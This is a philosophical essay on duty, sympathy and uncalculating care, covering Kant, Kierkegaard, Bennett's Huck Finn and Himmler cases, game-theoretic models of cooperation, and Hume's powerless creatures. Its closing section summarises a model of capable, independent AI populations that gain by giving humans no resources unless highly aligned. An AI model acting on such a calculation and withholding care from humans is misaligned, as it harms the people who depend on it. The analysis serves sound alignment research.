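The classic example comes from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant describes people who enjoy spreading happiness and have no selfish motive for it. He says that what they do is amiable and deserves praise, but has no true moral worth. He then imagines that one of them suffers a grief so great that he no longer feels anything for others, though he can still help them. If he rouses himself to help only because it is his duty, Kant thinks his action has moral worth for the first time.

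Readers have often found this repellent, as though Kant preferred people to help without feeling. Barbara Herman suggested a more charitable reading in 1981. In her example, a person sees a man struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy would lead the person to help him, even though he is probably a thief. On this reading, Kant accepts that sympathy is good but objects to relying on it alone, because it leads to the right action only when circumstances happen to be favourable.

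Herman's answer to Williams gives duty a second role. As Smyth explains, she distinguishes motives that move people to act from motives that only limit what they are willing to do. Thrift usually works in the second way, since it rarely makes people go shopping but limits what they buy when they do. The drowning woman's husband acts out of love, and the moral law only limits what he is willing to do, since he would not have saved her if doing so had been wrong. This is Railton's counterfactual condition, but Herman's version fits ordinary friendship better. Kant's test is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle, and everyone could give special help to the people they love in an emergency. So the husband doesn't have to show that his marriage does more good than anything else he could have done with his life.

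The two roles have opposite effects on how long care lasts. The philanthropist keeps helping out of duty when his feelings would have let him stop, whereas duty makes the passer-by at the museum stop when she still feels like helping. The sick man benefits from the first kind of duty, and the second could deprive him of help only if he wanted something wrong.

The philanthropist may still care about others even while his grief lasts. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that people have a duty to make the happiness of others their own end. If the philanthropist has done this, he takes food to a poor family because he wants them to eat. Duty only explains why he wants it, as the lover's belief does in Gabriele Taylor's definition of love. By contrast, if a man who merely wanted to have done his duty found that somebody else had already fed the family, he might feel that he had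 wasted his journey, or that he still owed them a meal.

Kant stipulates that the grieving man still helps out of duty, so his story does not show that duty is more reliable than sympathy in real life. Grief that destroys someone's sympathy may also take away the energy he needs to help. Kant himself wrote in the *Groundwork* that experience can never show for certain that even one person has acted from duty alone.

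Kant also did not rely on duty alone to motivate people. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he says that people should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings, because nature has given us sympathy to do what the thought of duty might not accomplish. He also says that a person who often succeeds in helping someone eventually comes to love them. The woman who visits the sick man only because she promised his late wife may come to care about him for his own sake.

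### Love as a command

Søren Kierkegaard, a Danish philosopher and Christian, argues in *Works of Love* (1847) that love is safe from change only when it is a duty. Spontaneous love can turn into hatred or jealousy, or lose its warmth through habit. But someone who loves because he is commanded to love his neighbour keeps that reason however his feelings change.

Kierkegaard imagines a person who hears a lover say "I cannot love you any longer" and proudly answers, "Then I can also stop loving you." He thinks this answer shows dependence, though it sounds independent, because the speaker's love lasted only as long as the other person returned it. The independent answer would be "Then I *shall* still go on loving you." He also thinks remembering the dead is a test of love. The dead cannot repay us, and they do not change, so if our love for them fades, the change must be in us.

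This is a good description of a reason that cannot run out. A wife's wit may fade and someone may change their will, but as Kierkegaard understands the command, nothing the other person does can cancel it. However, people often disobey commands, and they also lose their faith. Because Kierkegaard bases love on a command rather than on the other person, it depends on the lover's beliefs. Someone who loves his neighbour because God has commanded it may stop when he no longer believes in God, even if the command still holds.

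Kierkegaard says that a man's wife should be first of all his neighbour, and that her being his wife is a further detail of their particular relationship. This is more or less how John thinks about Anne, and Williams would have noticed the problem at once. Kierkegaard's neighbour is everyone, so the command to love one's neighbour, like Velleman's appeal to dignity, suits goodwill better than married love.

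### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

The objections to duty so far have been that it is cold or that people may not live up to it. A person can also do everything they believe duty requires and be wrong about what it requires. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett compares three people with bad principles and asks what happened to their sympathy.

Mark Twain's Huck is a boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they get nearer to the free states, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He believes Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and that he is helping to rob her. He is shocked when Jim talks about buying his wife out of slavery and getting someone to steal his children if their owner won't sell them. Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but Jim calls after him that Huck is his only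 friend. When two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck says white. Afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do right, rather than concluding that slavery is wrong, and he decides not to bother about right and wrong in future.

The case of Himmler, the head of the SS, had the opposite outcome. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, he spoke openly about the murder of the Jews. He said that most of them knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, and he praised them for having endured it and remained decent. Bennett takes this to show that Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims, treated it as a temptation, and overcame it out of what he saw as duty. Bennett also cites reports that Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions. One may doubt how much of this was sympathy, since Himmler had good reason to present mass murder as a sacrifice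 made by the murderers. But the speech would have made little sense to an audience that had never felt anything they needed to overcome.

Bennett's third figure is the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, who taught that the saved will feel no pity for the damned in hell. Bennett finds him worse in one way than Himmler, because Edwards seems to have had no sympathy left that might have corrected his principles. (Edwards only wrote about suffering, of course, while Himmler caused it.)

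Huck's failure to follow his conscience helps Jim, who stays free because Huck's care for him does not depend on Huck's moral beliefs. If Huck had cared about Jim only because he thought he ought to, he would have stopped once he believed that helping Jim was wrong. Bennett recommends that people check their principles and their sympathies against each other. He does not think people should always follow their sympathies, since a father may have to hold his screaming child still for an injection. Huck never checks his principles against his sympathy for Jim. It doesn't occur to him that what he feels might count against slavery.

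Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a mere feeling that opposes his reasons. Nomy Arpaly disagreed in *Moral Worth* (2002). Huck has spent weeks with Jim and talked with him about his hopes and fears. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he could not put this into words. On her reading, Huck acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. That would make his care more dependable than a passing rush of pity, because it rests on a fact about Jim that will not change.

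### Wanting only to do right

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) suggests what is wrong with the motives of someone who, unlike Huck, cares about other people only because it is right. A woman who wants to do what is right might want to do whatever turns out to be right, or she might want particular things that are in fact right, such as her friend's recovery or a fair share for her brother.

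Smith argues against philosophers who hold that people can judge something right without being at all moved to do it. When a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motives usually change to match. Smith thinks these philosophers can explain this change only by saying that her basic desire is to do right as such. Her concern for her friend would then derive from that desire. But good people care directly about honesty, and about their children and friends. Smith says that someone whose only basic moral desire was to do right would have a fetish, not a virtue, and he compares this with the husband's extra thought.

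The general desire to do right makes a person's care instrumental in an unusual way. If the woman visits her friend only as a means of doing right, she resembles the neighbour who wants the house, although her aim is more respectable. Her care would also depend entirely on her moral beliefs, so in Huck's place she would have handed Jim over.

However, a person can want to do right in general and also care about particular people. Hallvard Lillehammer replied to Smith in 1997 that the general desire can be admirable in someone whose other feelings have failed. Suppose a woman's elderly father, who treated her cruelly when she was a child, can no longer look after himself. She feels nothing for him and isn't sure what she owes him. If she visits him because she wants to do the right thing, whatever that is, few people would call her desire a fetish. Smith's argument is much stronger against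 someone who has only this desire than against someone who relies on it when other feelings fail.

### What would stop each visitor

Suppose one woman visits the sick man purely out of affection and another purely because she thinks it is her duty. If both lose someone close to them, the first is more likely to stop visiting, as Kant would expect. She might also stop if the man becomes tedious. And she may do wrong where the second woman would not, because her fondness for him gives her no reason to refuse if he asks her to help him hide money from his niece.

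But if both come to believe that illness is a punishment and that nobody should interfere with it, the second will stop with a clear conscience. She may also decide that she has done enough, or that she ought to spend her Thursdays on people who are worse off.

He would be safer with a visitor who is fond of him, feels obliged to keep coming through a bad winter, and has moral limits that forbid some favours but do not require her to compare him with everyone else. Her affection might make her doubt a cruel principle, and her sense of duty might make her visit when she would rather not.

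Even so, the two supports can fail together. Severe depression may take away her sympathy and her will to do her duty at once. A society that teaches people bad principles usually also teaches them whom to feel sorry for. The two men who question Huck on the river are hunting five people who have escaped slavery. When he lets them believe that his family is on the raft with smallpox, they are afraid to come closer, but they pity him and each float him a twenty-dollar gold piece on a board.

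## Game-theoretic models of help given without checking the cost

A visitor who comes out of affection or duty may never work out what she gives up by coming. People usually trust her more than a visitor who works it out every week, even if both have come equally often so far. Game theorists have tried to explain this trust, and to find out when people benefit from helping without checking what they give up. If a person does benefit from not checking, self-interest could explain why she helps even on days when helping is against her interest.

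### How far self-interest goes

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own points will both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

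They can do better if they may meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*), so someone who keeps cooperating can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points in all. Someone who defects now gets 5 at once but only 1 in each later round. Game theorists write *T* for the temptation to defect (5), *R* for the reward when both cooperate (3) and *P* for the punishment when both defect (1). Cooperation pays as long as

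*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

which here is 2/4, or 0.5. With an even chance of another round, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6 points. If the chance rises to 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting only 9.

Two players who deal with each other repeatedly may cooperate for years even though neither cares about the other. Hobbes's reply to the Foole relies on a similar idea. But two players who always defect also have no reason to change, so repeated dealings make cooperation possible but not certain.

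Self-interested players can't sustain cooperation if they know which round will be the last. If they know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth, so both will defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect next time whatever happens, so cooperating gains nothing and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This argument assumes that each player is sure how the other will reason, and people in experiments often cooperate anyway. But if two people cooperate only out of self-interest, their cooperation may depend on not knowing which interaction will be their last.

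The formula also treats the temptation to defect as fixed. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.8, but defecting is occasionally worth 50 points instead of 5. A player who expects 15 points from cooperating will defect in those rounds.

### The envelope game

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, study what happens when the temptation varies. They begin with an everyday observation, which is that a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses us more than one who asks how many pages it has. Their game has two players, here a helper and her partner, and each round has four steps:

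1. Chance makes the helper's temptation to let her partner down either low or high, and an envelope contains a note of which it is.
2. The helper decides whether to open the envelope.
3. She decides whether to help.
4. Her partner, who has seen both decisions, either ends the relationship or continues. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

If she helps, she gets *a* and her partner gets *b*. If she lets him down, she gets *c_l* when the temptation is low and *c_h* when it is high, while he gets *d*, a loss. Both *c_l* and *c_h* are larger than *a*, so in any single round she would do better by letting him down. The temptation is low with probability *p*, which is more than a half. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is less than zero, so he would be better off alone than with someone who helps only when the temptation is low.

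Suppose the woman who cannot drive gains 1 from each lift and loses 10 each time she is let down. A driver gets 1 from each lift he gives, perhaps because he enjoys the company. Nine times out of ten he would get 2 by staying at home, and one time in ten he would get 12. If he helps only when staying at home would get him 2, she averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 per round and would do better to take the bus.

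With a 0.8 chance of another round, the whole relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to the driver. If he always checks what he is giving up, she can rely on him only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the highest temptation:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c_h*

Since 5 is less than 12, he will let her down on the tempting day. For a driver who doesn't check, the condition is easier to meet:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p c_l* + (1 − *p*)*c_h*

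The right-hand side is the average temptation, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. The average matters because she will end the relationship if she sees him open the envelope. Once he has opened it, he may as well stay at home, which brings him 3 on average. If he leaves it closed and keeps driving, he can expect 5. So she can rely only on a driver who doesn't look, and he gives up the occasional 12 to keep the relationship.

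If the other numbers stay the same, a driver who looks is reliable up to a highest temptation of 5, and one who doesn't look is reliable up to 32. If the highest temptation rises to 40, the average temptation becomes 5.8, which is more than the relationship is worth, so even a driver who never looks would do better to let her down at once. The only remaining equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own) is that he always lets her down and she always leaves.

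She minds if a driver checks the cost only because a driver who checks will sometimes let her down. Hoffman and colleagues show that even a small chance of his checking makes it worth her while to watch for it. But she need not mind if his temptations are never large, or if his failures hardly hurt her. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut someone out of a deal but would gain little compared with what he would lose, so the other person need not mind if he weighs the two.

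The players don't have to work out the best strategy themselves. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated large populations in which the strategies with the highest payoffs became more common, as they might through evolution or imitation of successful people. From many random starting points, the populations settled on outcomes that matched the equilibria. People might therefore come to feel that looking at the cost is wrong without knowing why that feeling benefits them.

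This would explain some social norms that otherwise seem odd. Friends don't usually keep track of favours, and someone who repays one immediately may offend because he seems to have been counting. Suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage an engagement for the same reason. George might mind if Amal opened her dating app again, even if she then closed it and stayed with him.

### When they meet only once

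The driver's long-term gains depend on meeting the same woman again. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) removes that assumption. The partner sees whether the helper has looked at the cost, then decides whether to go ahead before the helper acts. If the partner walks away, both get nothing.

In one of their examples, helping gives both players 4. Letting the partner down gives the helper 1 on an ordinary day and 5 on a tempting one, and costs the partner 2 or 10 respectively. On ordinary days, then, helping is in the helper's interest anyway. What happens depends on how common those days are:

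| Share of ordinary days | What the partner expects from a helper who looks | What a helper who doesn't look expects from letting the partner down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.6 | 4.6, more than the 4 from helping | The partner walks away |
| 40% | −4.4 | 3.4, less than 4 | The helper doesn't look, and helps |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.8, less than 4 | The helper looks, and helps on ordinary days |

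Uncalculating help occurs when between 25% and about 71% of days are ordinary. Above about 71%, tempting days are rare enough that the partner can tolerate a helper who calculates. Hilbe and colleagues also find that uncalculating help is more likely to emerge if the helper is most tempted on the days when failure to help would hurt the partner most. If Dan would refuse the woman a lift only on the night she needs to get to hospital, she has a particularly strong reason to prefer a driver who doesn't check the cost.

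Their version also fixes a weakness in the original model, whose equilibrium requires a helper who has looked once to let her partner down from then on, even when she gains little by it. In reality she would probably still help when helping is easy, as she does in the one-off game.

Hoffman and colleagues deal with final meetings in another way, using a variation in which the helper learns how likely another round is only if she looks. If she never checks whether she will see the other person again, she doesn't know which round is the last, so she has no particular round in which to start defecting. They suggest that people may have learned or evolved to ignore who is watching, so that others can expect them to behave well when nobody is watching.

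### Help from someone who knows the cost

The helper in these games is reliable because she doesn't know the cost of helping. If she learned that the note said 12, she would compare 12 with 5 and let her partner down. Pettit's robust friend helps even when she knows the cost. Ruth may know that the hospital is two hours away and that she will miss a concert, and she drives there anyway.

This limits what the model can explain about love. Hoffman and colleagues apply it to the promise to stay together in sickness and in health, and suggest that people blinded by love are trustworthy because they don't look at the costs. That may be true on the wedding day, but a man who has nursed his wife for a month knows the costs, whether or not he wanted to find out, and she needs him to stay even though he knows them.

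The economist Robert Frank has an explanation that covers this case. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. Some opportunities are open only to people who can bind themselves to do things they will later not want to do, and Frank argues that certain tastes and feelings bind them. He developed the idea in a book the following year. As Collins (2012) summarises it in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop a person cheating even when cheating would serve his interests, and anger can make him punish a cheat even when he loses more than he gains by it.

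Suppose the neighbour would feel so guilty about stealing the £500 meant for the niece that he would rather lose £600. He posts the packet even though he knows exactly how much is in it and that nobody would find out if he kept it. If the sick man can see from the neighbour's face what sort of person he is, the neighbour gets the errand and whatever else comes from being trusted. A man without guilt would gain more from the theft, but the sick man would not have given him the money.

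This resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer, whose disposition other people can partly see. *Emotions as strategic signals*, an article on Frank's theory, argues that Frank is committed to a version of Gauthier's view and that criticism of Gauthier has badly damaged that view. Frank could still accept Parfit's point that it may be irrational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire, since the neighbour in his example posts the money because of how he would feel, whether or not that is rational on a selfish theory.

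A bigger problem is that an impostor who blushed as honest people do but still stole would do better than either an honest person or an ordinary thief. The impostor's descendants should become more common until nobody trusted a blush. Hoffman and colleagues mention this criticism in the case of love, since it seems possible to be in love today and leave tomorrow. One answer is that a single emotion causes both the blush and the honesty, so neither could easily persist without the other. That would make faking difficult, though people do fake feelings with some success.

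Hoffman and colleagues think their own theory needs only the more modest assumption that people cannot look while appearing not to. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that love satisfies it. The resulting commitment is also more limited. As Hilbe and colleagues explain, people who don't look have committed themselves only to ignoring the exact payoffs, so helping must still be worthwhile on average. People in Frank's theory, by contrast, may be bound to do things that would never be worthwhile. When the highest temptation rises to 40, the driver who doesn't look gives up, but a driver who would feel terrible about staying at home may keep driving.

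Guilt isn't the same as care. Someone who posts the money only to avoid feeling guilty is looking after himself. But love could also bind a person, and a man who stays with his sick wife because he loves her is thinking about her, not about how he would feel if he left.

### Showing someone that they matter

In the envelope game, checking the cost is a bad sign, but a visible cost can also reassure people. If a friend says she looked up the journey and is coming even though it takes four hours, nobody thinks less of her for checking.

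Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues explain in *Cooperating to show that you care* (2021) how costly help can show that the helper has an interest in how the other person fares. They describe Martu women, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, who share their catch roughly equally among everyone present. The best hunters give away the largest proportion and receive no extra meat in return. The women say they gain *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of living in a close group. A woman who has it can trust a friend to look after her children while she hunts.

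The model measures a person's stake in someone else on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, she gains whenever the other gains, and at −1 she gains whenever the other loses. A would-be childminder decides whether to give a mother some food. The mother then decides whether to leave her child with the childminder, who either watches the child or goes to sleep.

Some invented numbers show how the gift works. If the mother doesn't trust the woman, both get 0. If the mother trusts her and she watches the child, both get 1. If she sleeps instead, she gets 1.5 and the mother gets −1. A woman with stake *V* counts her own points plus *V* times the mother's, so watching is worth 1 + *V* to her and sleeping is worth 1.5 − *V*. She will watch the child if *V* is more than 0.25. The mother would like to know *V* but can't see it.

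Suppose that giving the food lowers the woman's payoff by 1.6 and raises the mother's by 1. A woman with no stake who gives the food and then sleeps ends up with 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so she won't give it. A woman with a stake of 0.5 who gives the food and watches the child ends up with 1 − 1.6 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 0.4, so she gains by giving it. The mother can therefore trust whoever brings the food. Because the gift takes more from the giver than it adds to the mother, nobody in the model would make it except to earn her trust. Barclay and colleagues find that even a useless gift can earn trust this way, which fits other models in which suitors give expensive things that nobody needs.

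The help has to be demanding enough to put off people who would betray the trust. By this standard, the neighbour's visits are very weak evidence that he cares about the sick man. Bringing a newspaper and putting out the bins takes little effort compared with the value of a house, so someone who cared nothing for the sick man would do it too. The neighbour inherits only when the man dies, so he may even benefit if the man's health gets worse.

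A woman with a high stake in the mother may not care about her for her own sake, because she may only need her as a hunting partner. Barclay and colleagues expect people to feel warmth and concern for those they have a stake in, but they say these feelings follow the stake imperfectly. A gift shows the giver's stake only at the time it was given. Barclay and colleagues note that stakes change, for example when somebody plans to leave the group, so people have to keep reassessing one another.

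A helper who checks the cost and then accepts a large one removes the doubt that checking raises, at least for that day, so the friend with the four-hour journey does not seem like Dan. The woman who can't drive still doesn't know what Dan would do if the journey took eight hours.

### If nobody can see who looked

People in the envelope game gain trust by not looking at the cost of helping, but only because their partners can see whether they looked. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, observe that in standard economic models nobody has a reason to stay ignorant if information is free, because a person could look in private and make perfect use of what she learned.

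In the worked example, a driver who looks in secret and helps only on ordinary days gets an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 a round. The relationship has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of surviving each round, so he can expect 2.1/(1 − 0.72) = 7.5 in total, compared with 5 for a driver who never looks. Looking in secret benefits the driver but leaves the woman worse off, and if she assumes that every driver does it, she will rely on none of them. This also hurts honest drivers, because they can't prove that they aren't looking.

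She doesn't have to catch every look. If she notices one in ten, a driver who looks secretly can still expect about 6. If she notices one in five and ends the relationship when she does, he can expect slightly less than 5 and would do better not to look. Even a fairly poor judge of character can therefore deter secret looking, provided that she doesn't also accuse drivers who never looked.

Hoffman and colleagues think that people show they are calculating by hesitating, blushing, stammering or asking questions. But these signs reveal only a calculation made at the time, and a partner who judged only by speed could be wrong about both quick and slow helpers. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper may have seen it on the printer that morning and counted the pages. A colleague who first asks about its length may want to know whether she can finish before the author's deadline.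 That is a concern about the author, and Hoffman and colleagues themselves say that we want people to weigh the costs to us, just not the costs to themselves.

*Can Strategic Ignorance Explain the Evolution of Love?* (Bear, 2019) reports that evolution favours people who look for better partners and let their own partners look too, unless being rejected by a partner who looks is extremely harmful. On this result, refusing to look does not explain the origins of love. This conflicts with Hoffman and colleagues' explanation of love, but perhaps less with the mathematics of their game, where looking also matters only when being let down does great harm. If each failure took 2 from the woman instead of 10, a driver who helped only on ordinary days would give her 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a round, so she would still gain by keeping him. The disagreement is partly about how bad it usually is to lose a partner,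 which no model can settle.

### Whether the models explain care away

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, an article on Frank's ideas, compares people who follow their feelings with ants, whose selfless behaviour benefits their genes. A reader might conclude that care is really self-interest, and that Frank has shown that the man nursing his wife is no better than the neighbour who wanted a house.

But the evolutionary origin of a desire, like any other origin, is a poor guide to its aim. Humans probably like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, yet someone who orders a diet drink wants only the sweetness. The man nursing his wife may likewise want only her comfort. Hilbe and colleagues explicitly distinguish the payoffs in their game, which are material benefits, from what the players want, and they use the payoffs to explain how a way of behaving could have spread.

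Hoffman and colleagues conclude that "authentic altruism" is possible, and that people like Gandhi or Mother Teresa might do good without expecting any reward. Because such people think only about the good they can do, others trust them more, and this trust could be worth more than the risk of dying as a martyr. If so, evolution need not eliminate final care.

But the argument shows only that altruists could do well, not that people who help without calculating are altruists. One driver may leave the envelope closed because he is thinking about the woman and it never occurs to him to open it. Another may leave it closed because he once worked out that 5 is more than 3, which makes his help instrumental even though he never checks the cost of a particular journey. A third may follow a rule that his parents taught him. All three make the same moves and get the same payoffs, so the game cannot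 be used to tell them apart.

The two drivers may behave differently when the numbers change. If the second driver learns that the highest temptation is now 40, he recalculates and stops driving. What the first driver does depends on whether his behavior comes from evolution or learning. The model is ambiguous on this point because Hoffman and colleagues use the same equations for both.

They predict that a single temptation won't make someone fall out of love, but that a lasting change in the burdens of a relationship or in the alternatives to it may, as when a person becomes unexpectedly successful. This makes sense if people learn from their own experience when not looking benefits them. Their love would then depend on the average temptation, and it could fade without their ever deciding that the relationship was no longer worthwhile. But if love evolved because it was beneficial on average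 over thousands of generations, the model doesn't imply that it will adjust to one person's success. A newly famous woman might go on loving her husband although she could now find a more desirable partner, much as people go on liking sugar when they have more than enough to eat.

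## When one side no longer needs the other

A famous woman who could easily replace her husband still has to reckon with him, because he can leave her, complain to her friends or take her to court. In *Of Justice*, a section of the second *Enquiry*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

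This follows from Hume's view of what justice is for. By justice he meant mainly the rules about property and promises, and he thought these rules bind people only where they are useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owns it. Hume thought that rules protecting the powerless creatures would be useless too, because the strong would suffer no inconvenience without those rules. He didn't take into account that the rules would be extremely useful to the creatures.

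His own examples suggest that gentle usage is weak protection. He says that people are plainly in this position with regard to animals. He also says that Europeans' much greater power tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position with regard to American Indians, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

Hume's defenders point out that he excluded the creatures from justice but not from morality. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, accepts this but asks how much protection humanity gives them. Humanity looks promising in one way, because it doesn't depend on getting anything in return, and we can feel it for people who don't know we exist. But Zagorac thinks that it "feels extensive, but acts narrow". We are sorry for almost anyone whose suffering we notice, but we mostly help those close to us. The creatures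 would also know what was happening to them, since, as *Hume on Resentment* observes, they are rational enough to obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior status.

### People who cannot contribute

Hume thought that kindness was a separate part of morality, but some philosophers have tried to base moral rules on mutual advantage alone. In *Applied ethics*, Eggers explains that under this view, called contractarianism, a norm is justified if rational, self-interested people would agree to it because they gain more with it than without it. His examples include Hobbes and Gauthier.

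Suppose a child is born with such severe disabilities that she will never work, keep a promise or threaten anybody. Self-interested people gain nothing by including her in their agreement. So the theory seems to imply that she has no claim on them, which is worse than a lack of motive to help her. Gauthier accepted much of this in *Morals by Agreement*, which places animals and people with severe congenital disabilities outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

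One reply from defenders of mutual advantage is that anybody might have a stroke tomorrow, so even selfish people would want a rule that protects those who can no longer contribute. This works for the sick man, who was once well, but not for the child, because adults making an agreement already know they were not born with her disabilities. Another reply is that the child's parents contribute and would refuse any agreement that left her out. That may protect her well while they are alive, but it does nothing for an orphan. It also makes her protection a concession to her parents, when most people think it is owed to her.

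A more practical reply is that nobody can draw a clear line between people who can contribute and people who cannot. Anyone who drew it would be tempted to abuse that power, so it is safer for everyone to protect all human beings. This is a good argument, but it would no longer apply if the line became easy to draw, and it doesn't protect other species, where the line is already clear.

Some defenders limit the theory's scope, saying that it explains the duties people can enforce on one another and that kindness covers the rest. This is consistent, but it means that the child, like Hume's creatures, can rely only on kindness. Zagorac also reports two readings on which Hume never meant to exclude any human being. Simon Hope thinks that human beings depend on each other too much for such an imbalance to arise. Jacqueline Taylor thinks that human beings can make their resentment felt "except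 in extreme cases", but the child is one of those cases.

Giving up self-interest doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. Followers of T. M. Scanlon ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject if everyone were looking for free agreement. According to the lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)*, people who looked for such rules without already believing that animals matter would not agree to give animals basic rights.

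Most discussions of Hume's passage put human beings on the stronger side. Brian Barry, whom Zagorac cites, pointed out that we would be on the weaker side if we met a species with far better technology.

### Exchange and care

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines a version of Barry's case in which the stronger side is artificial intelligence. Mohseni argues that as AI becomes more capable, the relationship will not keep benefiting both sides unless AI also cares about human beings. This challenges some people's hope that the benefits will continue because AI will always need human labour and institutions.

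In the model, a human population and an AI population divide one unit of resources. Three quantities describe the AI population:

- Its capability, *κ*, is how much it can achieve towards its own goals with each unit of resources.
- Its independence, *θ*, is the fraction of that output it could still produce without any human contribution. At 0 it depends on humans completely, and at 1 it does not need them at all.
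- Its alignment, *α*, is the weight it gives to how well humans do, as against its own output. Mohseni calls this motive care.

Each side has a baseline, which is how well it would do without the other. The human baseline is the position humans held before AI, which Mohseni sets at 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.632. Each side also has a disagreement point, which is how well it would do if bargaining broke down. The disagreement point can be lower than the baseline, because an AI population that has stopped cooperating with humans may still compete with them for land and energy.

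A relationship is mutualistic if both sides do better than their baselines. Mohseni calls it an exchange mutualism if both would still do better with an alignment of zero, and a care mutualism otherwise. If one of Hume's two farmers bought a machine that brought in his whole harvest, he would no longer gain by helping the other, so any help he still gave would have to come from care.

Care in this sense is broader than final care. Mohseni infers preferences from what AI systems reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states. A system that followed a fixed rule of helping people might therefore be as aligned as one that was concerned for them. But this kind of care can't be merely instrumental, because an aligned AI population will give up some resources even when it gets nothing back.

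### When exchange stops working

An AI population with no care for humans gives them resources only to keep their contribution coming. If its independence is *θ*, that contribution accounts for a fraction 1 − *θ* of its output, so the AI population will never give humans more than that fraction of the resources. Suppose humans need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and can do their work on a quarter or less. Exchange can then keep them that well off only while independence is below 0.75. At an independence of 0.6, their contribution accounts for 40% of the output, so a deal can benefit both sides. At 0.8 it accounts for only 20%, so the AI population would lose by giving them a quarter of the resources.

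Capability does not affect this limit. If the AI population becomes ten times as capable, its output rises tenfold both with human help and without it, so the fraction that humans add stays the same. Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that independence will rise with capability. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, the AI population's dependence on humans might never end.

Even below 0.75, humans may not get a good deal. Suppose that a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half of the 0.632 they had before AI. They would then accept anything even slightly better than 0.316. An AI population with enough bargaining power could offer them little more than that, as long as it was enough to keep them working, even if the AIs depended on humans completely.

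Humans may also be able to harm the AI population, which Hume's creatures could not do to humans. If the AI population is fully independent, humans can get the quarter they need only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. If they could destroy 5 units of output, that would be half of what an AI population with a capability of 10 can produce, but only a twentieth once its capability reaches 100. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests only on this threat as mutualistic, because the AI population would be better off without humans.

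If an AI population doesn't need humans, has nothing to fear from them and doesn't care about them, it loses by giving them anything. Repeated dealings don't change this, because a threat to stop cooperating works only against someone who would lose if cooperation ended.

Dependence also protects only the people whose contribution is hard to replace. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have got from a breakdown. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that AI needs. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else also has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. They need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when independence is only 0.5.

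### How much care would be enough

Once the AI population is fully independent, giving humans a share *x* of the resources costs it *κx* of its own output. In return it gets only the satisfaction, so to speak, of humans being as well off as before, which is worth 0.632 multiplied by the weight it gives them. It is better off with humans than without them only if

*α* × 0.632 > (1 − *α*) × *κx*

so its alignment must be at least

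*κx*/(*κx* + 0.632)

If humans need a quarter of the resources, the required alignment is at least about 0.80 at a capability of 10 and 0.98 at a capability of 100, however the two sides bargain. If the AI population has all the bargaining power, it stops giving resources once the next bit is worth more to the AIs than the good it would do humans. With Mohseni's formula for human well-being, the required alignment is then about 0.87 at a capability of 10 and 0.99 at 100.

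The specific numbers mean little because they depend on the units. If we measured the AI population's output in units ten times as large, its capability would be 10 instead of 100, and the minimum alignment required would fall from 0.98 to 0.80, even though the population would behave exactly as before. Mohseni's claim is that, whatever fixed units we use, the required alignment approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows.

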